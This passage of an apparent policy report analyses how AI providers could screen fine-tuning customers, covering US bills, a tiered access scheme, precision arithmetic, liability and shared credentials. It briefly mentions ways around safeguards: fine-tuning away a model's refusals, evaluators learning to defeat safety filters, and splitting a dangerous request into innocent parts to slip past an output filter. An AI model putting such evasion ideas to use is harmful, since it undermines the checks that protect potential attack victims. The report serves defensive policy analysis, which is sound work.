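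The bill as introduced doesn't mention fine-tuning or require developers to screen customers. Someone who fine-tuned a hosted model to write malware would probably not count as an attacker under the bill, because they wouldn't be using the model's answers to build another model. But the access controls the bill protects include identity checks, so a developer that ran such checks could more easily show that someone copying its model had evaded them.

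The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026. The next day the White House issued a memorandum on the same kind of copying, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the aim but recommends changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

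A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean companies from copying AI models. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

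The table describes four other bills, using the summaries in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). All four had been introduced but had gone no further by 3 August 2026. The summaries mention neither customer vetting nor fine-tuning, so the last column is an inference.

| Bill | What it would do | How it could affect screening |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report certain dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days | Could give providers somewhere to report a malicious customer |
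| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies able to cut off a risky account, user or pattern of use | Cutting off a user means knowing which accounts are theirs |
| FRONTIER Act | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits | Auditors could test any customer checks the framework promised |
| AI LEAD Act | Make developers liable for harm their systems cause | Would make admitting a malicious customer more expensive |

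Under the first of these bills, Commerce would consult developers and other experts before deciding which models and activities to cover, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Kill Switch bill followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senators were also negotiating a duty of care for leading developers and a government power to block unsafe models, but had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Even if it didn't mention vetting, a duty of care could lead developers to vet customers if courts came to regard vetting as a reasonable precaution.

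### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The scheme below is illustrative, not any company's policy. It sorts customers by what they want to buy, which a provider can determine more reliably than how dangerous they are.

| Tier | What the customer can do | What the provider asks for | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Tune a small or old model that is no better than the best open ones | Payment details | Automatic checks of the data and the tuned model |
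| Verified | Tune a stronger model with its normal safeguards | Identity of the person, and of a company's owners | The same checks, and bans that follow the person to new accounts |
| Restricted | Tune a model with reduced safeguards | A purpose, evidence for it and the names of users | Close monitoring, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision |

A school-software company that wants to fine-tune a small model to mark spelling tests would be in the basic tier. It would pay by card, and the provider would warn it that fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. An insurer that wants to fine-tune a stronger model to summarise claims would be in the verified tier. If its signatory had no passport, the provider could accept other good evidence of identity.

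A two-person security firm might want to fine-tune a model to write attack code for testing its clients' systems. The provider would ask for a client contract, the client's authorisation for the tests, and examples of the firm's earlier work. It would keep the tuned model on its own servers and check that the firm's use matched the contract. If the provider refused access, it would record a specific reason and tell the firm as much as it safely could. A reviewer could then consider new evidence, such as a reference from a client.

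Outside safety testers would also need the restricted tier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and reach its safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and could misuse or leak that knowledge. The paper recommends technical, legal and physical safeguards, and notes that these take up the developer's staff time. The demand on staff would limit how many customers the tier could admit.

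### Ten attackers among 10,000 applicants

Every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose that 10,000 customers apply to fine-tune models and 10 of them are malicious. A check stops 70% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. If the provider checks everyone:

malicious customers stopped = 10 × 70% = 7

honest customers refused = 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200

precision = 7 ÷ (7 + 200) ≈ 3.4%

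Now suppose that only 500 of the applicants want risky access, and that 8 of the 10 malicious customers are among them. If the provider checks only these 500:

malicious customers stopped = 8 × 70% = 5.6

honest customers refused = 492 × 2% ≈ 10

precision = 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 9.8) ≈ 36%

Precision rises because malicious customers make up 1.6% of the risky tier but only 0.1% of all applicants. The check itself is no better at telling honest customers from malicious ones. Tiering also saves staff time. If each check took two hours at $60 an hour, checking everyone would cost $1.2 million, while checking only the risky tier would cost $60,000.

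Tiered screening lets through 1.4 more malicious customers than checking everyone would. To stop them, the provider would have to check the other 9,500 applicants and refuse another 190 honest ones, or about 136 for each attacker stopped. But low precision alone is not a good reason to reject a check. If a refusal costs an honest customer $1,000 and an attack does $1 million of damage, the extra checks would prevent $1.4 million of damage and cost honest customers $190,000.

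### Base rates and displacement

The share of applicants who are malicious makes a big difference. In the table, the check is the same and four-fifths of the malicious applicants are still in the risky tier.

| Malicious applicants among 10,000 | Precision if the provider checks everyone | Precision if it checks only the risky tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 36% |
| 100 | 26% | 87% |

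Providers don't know which row describes them, because they never learn about some of the malicious customers they admit. A provider could get a rough idea by thoroughly auditing a random sample of jobs, but if only 1 in 1,000 is malicious, it would need to audit several thousand to find more than a few.

Displacement doesn't change the check's precision, but it reduces the harm the check prevents. If half of the 5.6 attackers stopped in the risky tier get what they need elsewhere, the check prevents 2.8 attacks and refuses 3.5 honest customers for each attack prevented. If 90% do, it prevents 0.56 attacks and refuses about 18 honest customers for each.

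Displacement is probably higher among the other 9,500 applicants, because open models can replace most of what they want to buy. If displacement is 90%, checking these applicants prevents only 0.14 attacks. That is worth $140,000 at the earlier prices, less than the $190,000 the checks cost honest customers. This is the best argument for leaving the basic tier almost unchecked, but it is weaker for a tier whose model is much more capable than the open ones.

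Malicious customers may also choose a lower tier to avoid the check. If 4 of the 8 in the risky tier do so, the check stops 2.8 malicious customers instead of 5.6, and precision falls to about 22%. The provider still gains something if the lower tier gives those four a weaker model, but separating the tiers achieves very little if they can tune the same model there and train away its refusals themselves.

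The assumption that the check refuses 2% of honest customers in both groups is probably too low for the risky tier. Honest people who want reduced safeguards include security researchers and biologists, whose work can look alarming. If the check wrongly refuses 10% of them, 49 honest customers lose access and precision falls to 10%. If everyone who is refused then appeals, and reviewers readmit 80% of the honest customers and 10% of the malicious ones, the number of honest customers refused falls back to about 10, and the provider still stops 5 of the 8 malicious ones.

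### Screening compared with the alternatives

A provider could inspect the fine-tuning job instead of the customer. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor flagged 56.2% of malicious jobs and raised false alarms in about 1% of its audits of honest ones. The table applies those rates to the 500 applicants in the risky tier. The combined rows assume that the two checks' errors are independent.

| Policy in the risky tier | Malicious stopped, out of 8 | Honest refused, out of 492 | Precision |
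|---|---|---|---|
| Screen customers | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| Inspect jobs | 4.5 | 5 | 48% |
| Refuse if either check raises an alarm | 6.9 | 15 | 32% |
| Refuse only if both do | 3.1 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Offer no fine-tuning | 8 | 492 | 1.6% |

The difference between the first two rows means little, because the 70% and 2% are invented and the auditor's false-alarm rate comes from only five honest jobs. The combined rows are more informative because they show that using both checks catches more attackers than either does alone. A provider might ask customers who fail only one check for more evidence and refuse only those who fail both. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, since a group skilled enough to disguise its training data can probably also invent a convincing company.

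Inspecting jobs can also catch accidental damage by honest customers, which customer screening misses. A provider should therefore inspect jobs in every tier, even if it checks identities in only some tiers.

Output filters that run separately from the model keep working after fine-tuning, but they are harder to compare because they act on individual answers rather than customers. Shah and colleagues suggest combining such a filter with customer checks. Everyone would use the same model, and a separate layer would require approval only when a request involved a dangerous capability. If this were applied to fine-tuning, a dentist could tune a strong model without being checked, while a customer who asked the tuned model for attack code would have to qualify first. The approach depends on the filter recognising dangerous requests, and a customer who splits one into many innocent-looking parts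 may get past it.

Offering no fine-tuning is the only policy in the table that stops all eight malicious customers. It takes no staff time, which may be why it appeals to companies that earn little from the service. But all 492 honest customers lose access, and the malicious ones can still turn to open models, so the policy may prevent far fewer than eight attacks. A provider can partly replace the lost access by offering approved customers a ready-made model with fewer refusals, as OpenAI does for security work. This helps a security researcher more than a company that needs a model trained on its own data.

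### Who should pay for mistakes

A provider decides how strictly to screen customers, but it suffers little from its mistakes unless a law or contract makes it liable. Most of the harm falls on the honest customers it refuses and on the victims of attacks by malicious customers it admits.

Liability for attacks would correct only half of this. In the worked example, about 485 customers pass the check in the risky tier, and 2.4 of them are malicious. If the provider had to pay $100,000 for each malicious customer it admitted, it would expect to pay $240,000, or roughly $495 per admitted customer. A provider that earned less than that from each customer would raise its prices or close the tier, and either would hurt honest customers. The AI LEAD Act could have this effect, since a refusal would probably not count as harm caused by an AI system.

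Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, would give certain developers immunity from civil claims if they met set conditions, according to Steptoe. If those conditions included customer screening, a provider would have good reason to complete the paperwork but much less reason to make sure the screening worked.

A reasonable compromise would make providers liable for attacks only if they had skipped or neglected their own checks, and would require them to compensate customers they wrongly refused. Regulators could use invented customers to test whether providers carry out their checks. Compensation need not cost much. If a provider paid $2,000 to each of the 10 honest customers it refused, the total would be about $20,000, or $40 for each of the 500 applicants. The provider could add this to the price of restricted access, so that the people who want the risky product pay for the wrongful refusals.

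### Shared bans and private credentials

A customer banned by one provider can apply to another, which may not know about the ban. Suppose that three providers each stop 70% of malicious applicants, and that their decisions are independent. A malicious applicant who tries all three has only a 34% chance (0.7³) of being rejected by all of them. If the providers share refusals, that chance rises to 70%, because the other two reject anyone the first one rejects.

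Sharing refusals among providers is much harder on honest customers. If three providers check applicants independently and each wrongly refuses 2%, almost none of the 9,990 honest applicants would be refused by all three, but if the providers share refusals, about 200 would lose access everywhere. A sensible compromise is to share only confirmed abuse, such as a tuned model that the provider has tested and found to be malicious, and not refusals for reasons like a blurred passport photo. Customers should also be able to challenge a shared entry.

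Competition law may discourage even this. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which is before both houses. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk, provided they give written notice first. Sharing details of a customer caught training a malicious model would probably qualify, but sharing a list of everyone who had failed an identity check might not.

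Providers could also share an identity check without sharing the customer's name. A trusted issuer, such as a bank or a government office, would examine the customer's passport once and put a digitally signed credential on their phone. When the customer applied for fine-tuning, the phone would send a mathematical proof that the credential was valid, along with a code made from the credential and the provider's name. The same person would always produce the same code for that provider, so a banned customer couldn't return under a new account. Another provider would receive a different code and couldn't link the two codes.

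Providers would then hold no passport images that could be stolen, and a customer with several suppliers would need only one check. But the privacy protection would also prevent providers from sharing bans, unless they agreed to use a common code. After an attack, investigators would need the issuer's help to identify the customer, so the system would need a way to reveal a name under a court order. OpenAI and Anthropic are not close to accepting such credentials, since both currently reject digital identity cards.

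Private credentials would suit the verified tier best, because a provider there mainly needs to know that the customer is a real person it hasn't already banned. They would be less useful in the restricted tier. A provider can't judge whether a security firm has permission to attack a client's systems without knowing who the firm and the client are.
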